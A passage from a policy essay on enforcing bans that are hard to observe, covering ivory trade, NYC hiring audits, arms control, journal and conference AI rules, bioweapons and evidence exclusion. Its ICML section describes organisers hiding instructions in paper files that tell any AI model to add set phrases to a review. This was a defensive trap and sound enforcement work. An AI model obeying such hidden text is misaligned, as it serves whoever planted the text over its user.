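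A licence works best when the people most likely to cause harm would want to hold one, and when officials have the resources to follow up false alarms. A total ban is easier to police if the main danger comes from people who would not seek a licence and few people have a lawful need for the capability.

### The ivory sale of 2008

An international sale of ivory in 2008 gave economists a chance to test whether legal trade hides illegal trade. In 1989 the parties to CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, banned international trade in ivory. They later allowed two sales from government stockpiles, hoping that legal ivory would take customers away from poachers. Nobody could measure the effect of the first sale, to Japan in 1999, because there were no consistent records of poaching. CITES then set up a monitoring programme in which field workers counted elephant carcasses and recorded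 how each animal had died. In July 2008 CITES approved China as a second buyer, and that autumn China bought 62 tonnes and Japan bought 45.

Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, examined records from 77 sites in 38 countries between 2003 and 2013. They measured the proportion of elephant carcasses that came from illegal killing, because a simple count would also have risen whenever field workers searched harder or there were more elephants to find. The proportion jumped by about 13 percentage points in 2008, and they estimated that illegal ivory production rose by about 66 per cent. Seizure data suggested that smuggling out of Africa rose by about 71 per cent.

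Hsiang and Sekar describe three ways a legal sale of ivory can affect poaching. It satisfies some of the demand, which reduces poaching. It may also make ivory more respectable, which brings in new buyers, and it may let smugglers pass off illegal ivory as legal. Hsiang and Sekar had some direct evidence of the last effect. China required a photo identity card for any legal carving larger than a trinket, but the photographs were tiny and many carvings looked alike. According to a journalist they quote, dealers sold carvings without their cards and then used the cards for carvings made from smuggled ivory.

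The idea that the sale made ivory respectable has less support. *Study finds public opinion on ivory in China shifts over two decades* (McAlpine, 2023) describes a machine-learning analysis of Chinese public opinion. Many conservationists had expected the sale to make opinion more favourable to ivory, but the researchers found the opposite. Demand could still have grown, because buyers are only a small part of the public. But if the sale did increase poaching, this result makes masking the more likely explanation.

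The MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group (2016), which advises CITES on monitoring elephant killings and the ivory trade, called Hsiang and Sekar's study fundamentally flawed. It said poaching rose steadily from 2006 to 2011, apart from a brief dip in 2009, with no jump in 2008. The group also objected that the study gave a site with a handful of carcasses as much weight as a site with hundreds. It listed other possible causes of the rise, including the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and a general rise in the trade in luxury goods.

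Hsiang and Sekar replied in *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016). When they gave each site a weight based on its average number of carcasses, the estimated jump fell only from 0.129 to 0.128. They rejected weights that vary from year to year, because years with more poaching produce more carcasses and would therefore count for more. They also pointed out that shipping costs fell in 2009, too late to explain a jump in 2008, and that Chinese sales of gold, jewellery and diamonds showed no similar jump.

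Do, Levchenko and Ma make a second criticism that is harder to dismiss. In *To trade or not to trade elephant ivory?*, they split the sites by size and found the jump only at the small ones. The large sites showed only a steady upward trend, and seven of them accounted for just over half of all the illegally killed elephants in the data. At a site with three carcasses, reclassifying one can double the measured rate of poaching. Do and colleagues calculated that if field workers had wrongly recorded just seven deaths at the smallest sites in 2008 as illegal, the jump would no longer be statistically significant. They suggest that new funding and training may have changed how field workers classified carcasses. Hsiang and Sekar, however, say their analysis found a similar jump at sites of different sizes.

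Do and colleagues also found no marked change in ivory prices in Africa or China in 2008. Hsiang and Sekar had argued that prices are a poor guide, because new buyers push them up while easier smuggling pushes them down. That argument is reasonable for China but less convincing for Africa, where poachers would presumably kill more elephants only if they were paid more or could do so at little extra cost.

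The evidence that the sale caused a sudden rise in poaching is therefore weak, but the critics did not find the lasting fall that supporters of the sale had hoped for either. China's later total ban on ivory provides a rough test of the opposite policy. *No Trade, No Killing* (Shi, Xu and Zhou, 2024) found that poaching fell by about half when the ban took effect, and that seizures fell too. We would expect this if legal trade had been hiding illegal trade, but also if the ban had simply put buyers off.

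### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has tried to regulate a use of AI that outsiders can seldom see. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The law is a conditional ban rather than a licence, because employers do not need permission in advance. But as with a licence, lawful use can mask unlawful use, since some employers use software lawfully without an audit.

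The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in these decisions. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool that scores applicants if the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than anything else or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer whose recruiters consider the score along with several other factors can decide that the law does not apply, and nobody outside the company can easily check how much the score mattered.

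For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Some of the other employers may have used no such software, and others may have decided that theirs did not count, so a missing audit does not show whether an employer has broken the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

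The published audits may also give too favourable a picture. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but an employer with a bad result has a good reason to decide that the law does not cover its tool.

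In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. The review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the department had found one. This suggests that the law's design was only part of the problem, because people who looked harder found more. But the 17 violations were only possible ones, and the auditors faced the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers.

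The law was still in place in September 2026, when the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) described it as the first of its kind in the country. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It also has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) told clients to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general.

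More inspectors will help, but an employer can still stay silent and leave them to work out why. The city could instead require every large employer to state whether it uses software to score applicants and, if it claims an exemption, to give the reason. Anyone could then see which employers had broken the rule by staying silent, and investigators could check whether the others' statements were true. A complete ban on scoring software would need no audits, but inspectors would still have to find out whether recruiters were using it.

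### Limits and total bans in arms control

Governments face the same choice when they negotiate over weapons, but they also distrust each other's inspectors. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that agreement depends on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need close access to tell them apart. If the technology is also widely integrated, that access would expose unrelated military and commercial secrets. A state may then refuse inspections even if it intends to comply, and its rivals won't sign an agreement without inspections.

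A total ban can reduce the access inspectors need. If a treaty allows each side 100 missiles, an inspector who sees one still has to know how many others there are, whereas under a total ban that one missile is enough to prove a violation. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so neither side had to count a permitted force.

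Even under that ban, permitted missiles could mask banned ones. The Soviet Union had to destroy its SS-20 missiles but could keep making the longer-range SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled the SS-20's. The treaty therefore let American inspectors stay at the gates of the factory in Votkinsk for up to thirteen years and scan the missile canisters that left it.

A total ban can fail badly when lawful work provides good cover and there are no inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons completely but allows research and production for peaceful purposes, and equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The convention has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for nearly two decades, partly through an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines.

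A small violation can matter more under a ban than under a limit. Ten hidden missiles make little difference if each side openly has a thousand, but they could be decisive if the other side has destroyed all of its own. A government may therefore want more certainty that others will comply before it accepts a ban, and may demand more intrusive inspections, even though violations of a ban are easier to recognise.

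## Norms and compliance when nobody can check

A ban that nobody can enforce may still make people feel guiltier about doing what it forbids, or harm their reputation more if they do it. Lawyers call this an expressive effect of law. Cass Sunstein's *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) gives the example of laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs. The police rarely enforce these laws, but owners learn from them what their neighbours expect, and may feel ashamed if they leave the mess on the pavement.

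In *The Expressive Powers of Law*, Richard McAdams (2015) explains how a law can change behaviour without changing anyone's values. Because politicians depend on public opinion, a new ban is evidence that many people disapprove of the act. Anyone who dislikes disapproval then has a new reason not to do it. A law can also help people coordinate. At a crossroads with no police in sight, drivers obey a give-way sign because each expects the others to obey it and nobody wants a crash.

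Both effects are weaker when the act is hidden. The dog owner has to worry that a neighbour is watching, and the driver can see the other car, but nobody sees a scientist paste a confidential paper into a chatbot at home, so only her conscience can stop her.

When an organisation uses a banned capability, other people usually know. If a manager at the identity-card office asks an analyst to sort citizens by their politics, she can answer that it is illegal, which is easier than saying she finds it distasteful. The ban also gives her a definite violation to report and gives a journalist or regulator a reason to listen. Employees and journalists have exposed at least one customer of a cloud company in this way.

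A rule can also work by forcing people to hide what they do. When UC Berkeley's law school banned nearly all use of AI in students' work, a critic called the ban unenforceable. Kotsko, in *Every law is unenforceable*, replied that people commit murder and drive drunk every day, and nobody concludes that the law should allow either. He bans AI in his own courses and is sure he has missed some violations. But students who have to hide their use can't discuss it as though it were normal, and he hopes hiding it will make them ashamed.

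Secrecy may also protect a norm, because students who never see anyone cheat may believe that few do. But secrecy keeps students from asking where the limits are, and teachers from learning how common cheating is. If students who obey the ban get worse marks than those who don't, the ban harms the honest ones, much as unenforced insider-trading laws seem to have done in emerging markets.

### Coin flips and dice

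Economists have measured how honest people are when nobody can catch them. In a typical experiment, a volunteer flips a coin in private and gets money for reporting tails. The experimenter can't tell whether any one volunteer lied, but if far more than half report tails, some of them did.

*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. In the coin experiment, about 62 people in 100 would then report tails: the 50 who flipped tails and about 12 of the 50 who flipped heads. Larger rewards made little difference, though even the largest were only about $50.

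Abeler and colleagues concluded that people want both to be honest and to look honest. When people are paid more for reporting a higher die roll, they report the second-highest number more often than chance would predict, presumably because the highest looks suspicious. So even people who can't be caught lying may give up some of the gain to avoid looking dishonest.

Some people therefore follow a rule even when they cannot be caught breaking it. But honesty is easy in these experiments. The gain from lying is small, participants are under no pressure from a boss or a deadline, and a coin toss leaves no doubt about the honest answer. Officials or scientists who use a forbidden AI tool may gain far more, and they can often persuade themselves that the rule was not meant for their case.

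Average honesty can also mislead, because dishonest people may be drawn to particular jobs. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked Indian university students to roll dice in private and report the results. Students with improbably high totals were more likely to want government jobs. If dishonest people are also more likely to seek access to a dangerous capability, the honesty of the general public is a poor guide to the honesty of applicants.

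### Disclosure rules at scientific journals

Scientific publishing is a more direct test, because authors can use AI to write a paper without the editor seeing. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 leading journals and 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. They estimated how much text in large groups of papers came from AI, using a statistical method that can't determine whether a particular paper contains AI text. The share rose steeply from 2023, with no significant difference in growth between journals with and without an AI policy.

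This is weak evidence about whether bans on AI work, because only 27 of the 5,114 journals had one. Another 3,556 required authors to disclose their use of AI, 2 allowed it without disclosure, and He and Bu found no policy at the other 1,529. An author who discloses using AI obeys the rule at almost every journal that has one, so there was little reason to expect less AI writing at those journals. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, and some policies may have come too late to affect the papers.

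The number of disclosures is a better test of a disclosure rule. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about one in a thousand, disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate rose to 0.43 per cent in early 2025, but the estimated share of AI text was still about 40 times as high.

The true rate of disclosure is probably somewhat higher, because He and Bu counted statements in the methods and acknowledgements sections, while some journals ask for them elsewhere, such as in a cover letter. Even so, only an enormous undercount could close a gap of 40 to 1. About two thirds of the 76 papers came from journals with a policy, and about 70 per cent of all the journals had one, so there is no obvious sign that the policies produced the disclosures. Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, also notes that the analysis does not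 show that policies caused the increase.

Authors may have a good reason not to disclose that they used AI. Mirończuk describes an experiment in which 402 Americans judged a researcher who had delegated part of a project. They trusted the researcher less if the work had gone to an AI model than if it had gone to a doctoral student. The participants were not scientists, and editors might react differently. But if authors expect to lose trust by disclosing AI use and to keep it by staying silent, the norm against using AI discourages them from following the rule on disclosing it.

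The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use when they submit a paper. It got more disclosures, but fewer than 25 per cent of authors disclosed their use, according to Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

The association also provides one of the few tests of an outright ban. In late 2023 it prohibited reviewers, the scientists who advise a journal on whether to publish a paper, from using AI. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran the reviews at ten of its journals through an AI detector. The number of reviews with AI text fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023, before rising again. They describe this as a fall of more than 50 per cent, but the counts show a fall of about a quarter, which could easily be due to chance. In 2024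 the detector found AI text in 4.8 per cent of the reviews. The ban may have slowed the increase, but nobody can say by how much without a comparison with similar journals that had no ban.

### Countries where ChatGPT was unavailable

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) looked for signs that scientists there used it anyway. The researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish copies of them, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart, partly from words such as "delve" that ChatGPT overused. They then ran the program on preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal publishes them.

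By August 2023, before the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the general public, the program found signs of ChatGPT in about 22 per cent of preprints from China and 11 per cent of those from countries with legal access. During ChatGPT's first ten weeks, when it had no major rival, the share did not differ significantly between countries with and without access.

Chinese scientists may have had more reason to use ChatGPT because they publish in a foreign language. Bao and colleagues therefore compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and still found slightly more use where ChatGPT was unavailable. This makes it less likely that the restriction prevented much use, but China and South Korea differ in other ways. The program also read only abstracts, so it would miss any use of ChatGPT for other tasks. Some scientists may have used other chatbots in the later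 months.

The study is better evidence about access controls than about norms. People in China could buy foreign phone numbers, ready-made accounts or a connection through a computer abroad, so access was cheap and easy to get. A scientist who wanted better English also had little reason to feel ashamed of evading a foreign company's list of supported countries. Under these conditions, even a modest benefit is enough to lead people to evade a restriction.

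Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023, after its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) examined the work of about 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and two neighbouring countries. They reported that the Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy began using tools to bypass internet blocks.

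Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced this result with nearly the opposite, using data on more than 36,000 programmers and broader measures of output. Less experienced Italian programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the block, perhaps because they no longer lost time on ChatGPT's mistakes. Experienced programmers showed no overall change. They now described the evidence that people evaded the block as "tentative".

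Some Italians probably stopped using ChatGPT for a few days, since their output changed. But neither version measured how many stopped, and programmers could still use other AI tools. The authority's order applied to OpenAI, not to its users, so programmers who got around the block had no duty of their own to feel guilty about breaking.

### Hidden instructions at a conference

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested a ban among people who had agreed to it. The conference received 24,661 papers in 2026. At conferences like this one, other researchers review each paper, and many are required to review because they have submitted their own.

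ICML set two rules for reviewers. The first banned large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The second, more permissive rule let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Authors could insist on the ban for their papers. Reviewers could choose one rule or accept either, and about half accepted either. The organisers did not impose the ban on any reviewer who had strongly preferred the permissive rule.

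The organisers then set a trap by hiding instructions in each paper's file, where a human reader would not see them, for any AI model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases without noticing.

Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the trap caught 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked each review, in case the reviewer had only mentioned the hidden text. The conference deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers. The other 108 reviewers had no active paper that depended on their reviewing. The conference also removed 51 reviewers entirely, because the trap had caught more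 than half of their reviews.

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its main advantage is that the organisers choose the phrases at random, so they can calculate, without knowing how people write, how likely an honest reviewer is to use both by accident. ICML put the chance of even one false accusation among all the reviews written under the ban at 1 in 10,000.

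But the trap could not catch reviewers who asked a chatbot about the paper and then wrote the review themselves, or who reworded the chatbot's text. News of the hidden instructions spread early in the review period, so reviewers could find and remove them. Some AI models also did not follow the instructions, although most followed them more than 80 per cent of the time in tests before the deadline. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap may have caught only some of the most careless violations.

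The 795 reviews were about 1.5 per cent of those written under the ban. The true rate of violations would be 3 per cent if the trap caught half of them, and 45 per cent if it caught one in thirty. The count alone isn't enough to work out which is closer.

### What AI detectors get wrong

A detector that reads the finished text can catch reviewers who avoided the trap, but its error rate is harder to calculate. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on some 50,000 reviews. They took human reviews from before 2018 and had AI models polish them or write new ones.

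| Kind of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written entirely by AI, correctly identified | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Written by a human, wrongly labelled AI | 0% | 1% |
| Written by a human and polished by AI, labelled AI | 3.1% | 3.4% |

Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors of AI-generated text. According to *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026), Pangram's maker reports that the detector wrongly flags about 1 in 10,000 human texts. The results for human reviews may overstate the detectors' accuracy, because both companies could have trained their detectors on the same public reviews.

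Polished reviews cause the most trouble, because many conferences allow them. Saha and colleagues calculate that at a conference with 75,000 reviews, an error rate of 3 per cent would mean 2,250 false accusations. Under a complete ban, polishing is a violation too, so the same accusations would be correct. A detector may still mistake some polished reviews for human ones.

A detector's settings can also change its results greatly. Another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS (2026), required authors to substantially write their own position papers, which argue for a point of view, and to attest that they had. The detector Pangram divides a paper into passages and labels each one. It labelled at least nine tenths of the text as AI-generated in 42.7 per cent of the papers when it used its usual passages of 250 to 350 words, but in only 12.7 per cent when it used passages of about 100 words.

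The organisers used the shorter passages and rejected 178 of 969 papers. For another 123, they asked for evidence of how the paper had been written, such as earlier drafts. A signed statement did not stop everyone, since for 22 of the rejected papers the authors had denied using AI or left the question blank, although Pangram flagged at least half of the text. ICLR, a third conference in the field, is more cautious and uses detectors only to pick out suspicious papers and reviews. It punishes someone only if a person then finds concrete evidence, such as references to papers that don't exist.

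### The randomised test of ICML's ban

Half of ICML's reviewers had accepted either rule, so the organisers could randomly assign some of them to one or the other. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results for 1,008 reviewers under the ban and 912 under the permissive rule. Of the 500 reviews tested from each group, Pangram classed 48.2 per cent as human-written under the ban and 35.4 per cent under the permissive rule.

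The ban therefore reduced the share of reviews with signs of AI from 64.6 to 51.8 per cent, or by about a fifth. The margin of error on the difference is roughly 6 percentage points either way, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the best available evidence that banning a nearly invisible use of AI changes behaviour. It also suggests that the change can be small, since about half of the reviews under the ban still had signs of AI.

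Some of those reviews may have broken no rule, because ICML exempted spelling and grammar checkers, some of which now use AI. But Saha and colleagues found that detectors seldom labelled a review as AI because of such light corrections, and Pangram flagged none of their purely human reviews. Permitted corrections and false positives are therefore unlikely to account for half of the reviews.

The results of an anonymous survey were much more favourable. Of the reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 22.5 per cent admitted using AI, compared with 91.5 per cent of those under the permissive rule. But fewer than one in ten of ICML's reviewers answered, and the best reviewers were over-represented. Kim and colleagues also excluded anyone the conference had caught. Some respondents may have lied, and others may have forgotten what they did, since the survey took place two months after the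 reviewing ended.

Unlike Pangram, though, the survey could pick up AI use that leaves no mark on the text of a review, such as using it to understand the paper. About two thirds of the reviewers who used AI said they had done this. If the ban stopped many people from doing so, it reduced AI use by more than a fifth. Both methods suggest that the ban reduced AI use, but the true rate of compliance could lie almost anywhere between the two estimates.

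The experiment also cannot show whether reviewers complied out of conscience or fear of being caught. Reviewers under the ban knew that the conference might reject their own papers for breaking it, and many had probably heard about the hidden instructions. Among reviewers who did not use AI and explained why, 61.7 per cent mentioned the policy. Presumably some of them wanted to keep their word and others did not want to get caught. About 22 per cent cited independent judgement or responsibility, reasons that would still apply without any enforcement.

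Personal consent might make a ban stronger. A reviewer who breaks a rule he agreed to also breaks a promise, and can't plausibly say that nobody told him about the rule. After the rejections, some reviewers wrote to the organisers to admit what they had done and accept responsibility. Pangram classed 59 per cent of reviews as human-written when the reviewer had chosen the ban, and 47 per cent when the reviewer had merely accepted it. This gap may not be due to consent, because people who choose a ban on AI probably use less of it anyway. Under the permissive rule there was a similar but less certain gap between reviewers who had accepted either rule and those who had asked for permission to use AI.

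ICML's ban also had little moral support. Only 16 per cent of reviewers preferred it to the alternatives, and in every group that Kim and colleagues surveyed, at least 93 per cent thought reviewers should be allowed to use AI for at least one purpose. Reviewers who admitted inappropriate use often blamed their workload or said they had not known what was allowed. They could also see little harm in it. Papers got almost identical scores and acceptance rates under the two rules, and three quarters of the reviewers who used AI said it saved them time.

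Reviewers followed the permissive rule no better than the ban. In the survey, 36.5 per cent of those under the permissive rule admitted at least one explicitly prohibited use, such as asking AI to draft part of a review or list a paper's weaknesses. The figure under the ban was 22.5 per cent, but the comparison isn't a fair test because reviewers under the permissive rule had often asked for it. Still, the result fits some respondents' complaint that once AI is open on the screen for a permitted task, it is tempting to use it for a prohibited one.

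### The ban on biological weapons

Scientists reviewing papers had weak reasons to obey and could save a good deal of time by disobeying. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectors, but it bans something most people find abhorrent. It took effect in 1975, and nearly every country has joined.

The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, yet its secret weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*). In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson and colleagues (1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*) later mapped where the victims had been during the day and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Visible evidence emerged only after this deadly accident, and outsiders argued about its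 cause for more than a decade.

Insiders eventually exposed the programme, but only after tens of thousands of employees had kept quiet for about fifteen years. Many knew only their own part of the work, and anyone who spoke out risked prison. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

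The programme also shows why shared expectations matter. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States was secretly doing the same. He changed his mind only after touring American sites in 1991. A Soviet scientist who assumed the United States was cheating could regard his own work as defence, and the treaty gave him no way to check.

Other countries mostly seem to have obeyed the treaty. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty, and no defector or archive has since revealed a new American programme to build them. South Africa and Iraq ran secret programmes in the 1980s. But no government openly claims a right to such weapons, and those that have had them have hidden or denied it. Few military scientists outside those programmes would have wanted to admit to such work at a conference.

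It is hard to know how much of this restraint the norm explains. President Nixon's advisers told him that biological weapons added little to the American nuclear arsenal, so the United States gave up something it hardly needed. The record may also overstate how much restraint there was, because it leaves out any programme that stayed secret. Still, the taboo probably made a difference in countries where scientists could refuse to take part and journalists could publish what they learned. It did much less in the Soviet Union, where the state wanted the weapons and could silence anyone who objected.

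### When norms are strong enough

How much compliance a ban needs depends on the harm that one violator can do. If 5 per cent of reviewers disobey a ban on AI, they spoil a few reviews, but when one violation could cause a disaster, everyone has to obey. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all of them obey is about 77 per cent with 5 parties and less than 1 per cent with 100. A norm might therefore restrain a handful of AI developers from using a dangerous capability, but it could not be the only protection once thousands of people have that capability on their own computers.

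A violation can be more likely to come to light when more people inside the organisation know about it. If 20 employees know and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64 per cent. If only 3 know, it is about 14 per cent. This assumes that they decide independently and can speak safely, which Soviet scientists could not. Laws that protect whistleblowers can therefore make a ban on hidden use much stronger, even if inspectors never see the use.

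People also have to agree that the act is wrong. Most biologists would probably be horrified if a colleague worked on a weapon, but many reviewers probably wouldn't mind if a colleague asked a chatbot to explain a theorem. A ban can't create agreement by itself, although a clear rule may help it grow. The gain from breaking the rule also has to be small enough for conscience to outweigh it. A reviewer might give up an hour's convenience to keep a promise, but a company that expects a forbidden capability to put it a year ahead of its rivals has a far stronger reason to find an excuse.

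The staff at the identity-card office would probably agree that sorting citizens by their politics is wrong, and the analyst told to do it could refuse. But a government that fears losing an election might gain a great deal from the resulting list, and it could avoid the analyst. An official with access to the photographs and a capable AI model could have the model write the sorting program and then run it himself, so nobody else would have the chance to object.

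## Evidence exclusion and police surveillance tools

Police can use a surveillance tool in secret, but they often need a judge to admit the evidence it produces. Courts can therefore discourage a forbidden method without watching for every use of it. If the judge refuses, the police lose evidence they wanted, even if nobody punishes the officer who broke the rule.

Suppose a detective runs a banned face search on a picture from a street camera. The search leads him to a man's flat, where officers find a gun. The man's lawyer learns of the search and asks the judge to suppress, or exclude, the evidence. If the judge agrees the search was unlawful, the prosecution can use neither the match nor the gun, because the police found the gun only through the match. After a few such defeats, detectives may decide the method isn't worth using when they want a conviction.

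### How much exclusion takes away

A conviction is only part of what an officer may gain from a forbidden search. Exclusion can remove only that part, and only if the defence traces the evidence to the forbidden method and a judge then suppresses it. If q is the chance that both happen, exclusion reduces the officer's expected gain by q times the value of a conviction to the officer.

The investigator in the earlier example stands to gain 100 from a forbidden search. His norm and acquisition costs are 50 and his expected penalty is 20, so he searches only if exclusion leaves him more than 70 of the gain.

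| Courtroom part of the gain | q | Gain left after exclusion and costs | Does he run the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 2 | No |
| 60 | 50% | 20 | No |
| 60 | 10% | 44 | Yes |
| 20 | 100% | 30 | Yes |

If most of what an officer gains from a search comes from winning in court, excluding the evidence stops him when q is at least one half. If most of the gain comes from elsewhere, he runs the search even when the judge is certain to throw out the results.

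An officer who wants to know who attended a protest does not need a judge to accept the answer. Officials who want to frighten protesters may even prefer people to know about the search. The identity-card office could use its list of opposition voters for years without taking anyone to court. An officer can also use the result as a lead and follow the person it identifies until he finds other evidence.

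British law on intercepted calls suggests that a surveillance method can be useful even when it produces almost no evidence for court. To keep interception methods secret, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 generally bars lawyers from using the content of intercepted calls and messages as evidence, even when the interception was lawful. The authorities still obtain thousands of interception warrants a year, because the calls help them decide whom to watch and where to search. Since this interception is lawful, though, neither conscience nor fear of a penalty holds them back.

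### The American rule and its exceptions

The US Supreme Court excluded unlawfully seized evidence from federal trials in 1914 and from state trials in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961). The rule mainly enforces the Fourth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The rule covers both evidence the police obtain unlawfully and further evidence it leads them to, which lawyers call the fruit of the poisonous tree.

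Judges admit unlawfully obtained evidence if the police also got it from a separate lawful source, or would inevitably have found it. They also admit it if officers relied in good faith on a warrant, a statute or an earlier court ruling that turned out to be invalid.

Defendants can object only to a violation of their own rights. In the 1970s a private investigator working for American tax officials took a visiting banker's briefcase from a flat while the banker was out at dinner, and the officials photographed about 400 documents. They used what they learned to prosecute one of the bank's customers. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), the Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the theft had violated the banker's rights, not the customer's.

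The exclusionary rule also does little to enforce bans set by ordinary legislation. In *Virginia v. Moore* (2008), the Supreme Court declined to exclude evidence police found after an arrest that state law did not allow, because the arrest did not violate the Constitution. Evidence an officer obtains by breaking a city's ban on face recognition may therefore still be admissible.

Congress can write separate exclusion rules, but its rule for wiretaps covers only phone calls and spoken conversations. When Congress extended the wiretap law to email and other electronic messages in 1986, it did not extend the exclusion rule to them. If police intercept someone's messages in a way that breaks only the wiretap law, that person can sue for damages but can't have the messages excluded as evidence.

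European courts have more discretion. In *Khan v. United Kingdom* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights found that police had violated a man's privacy by bugging a house without a proper basis in law. Although the recording was almost the only evidence against him, the court held that his trial was fair because he had been able to challenge its use. In a 2024 case about hacked phones, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a criminal court must disregard evidence that is likely to weigh heavily in its findings if the defendant can't comment on it effectively. A European defendant therefore has a stronger claim if the police hide how they got the evidence than if they got it unlawfully but disclose how.

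### Whether exclusion changes what police do

Researchers have argued for more than fifty years about whether excluding evidence deters illegal searches. Oaks (1970), in *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure*, reviewed the available evidence, including police records from Cincinnati before and after *Mapp*, and found too little to prove or disprove a deterrent effect. Orfield (1987), in *The Exclusionary Rule and Deterrence*, interviewed narcotics officers in Chicago, who told him that losing evidence had taught them the law and led them to seek more warrants, though officers may exaggerate how well they follow the rules.

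Atkins and Rubin (2003), in *Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates*, compared states that adopted the exclusionary rule only because of *Mapp v. Ohio* with states that already had it. They estimated that the change raised burglary by 6.3 per cent and robbery by 7.7 per cent. If they are right, the rule must have changed police behaviour, since it could not have affected crime if officers had ignored it. But crime rose sharply across the country in the 1960s, and the two groups of states may have differed in other ways.

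Some officers changed only their testimony. *Effect of Mapp v. Ohio on Police Search-and-Seizure Practices in Narcotics Cases* (Columbia Journal of Law and Social Problems, 1968) examined arrests in New York. After the ruling, officers testified much more often that a suspect had dropped his drugs on the ground, where they could lawfully pick them up. Suspects are unlikely to have changed their behaviour that much in the same year.

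Together, these studies suggest that excluding evidence has some effect when officers expect to defend a search in court. But they mostly concern searches of pockets, cars and homes, and people know when an officer has searched their pockets. When police use a hidden tool, the defence may not know there is anything to challenge.

### Cell-site simulators

A cell-site simulator imitates a phone mast. Nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identifying numbers. An operator who moves it around can locate a particular phone, even inside a building. The best-known model is the StingRay.

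American police bought cell site simulators under secrecy agreements with the FBI. Baltimore's agreement dates from 2011. Campbell Law Observer's *Cell Site Simulators Meet the Fourth Amendment* quotes a term that forbade the police to reveal anything about the device "other than the evidentiary results". A detective could therefore testify that he had found a suspect at a certain address but could not explain how.

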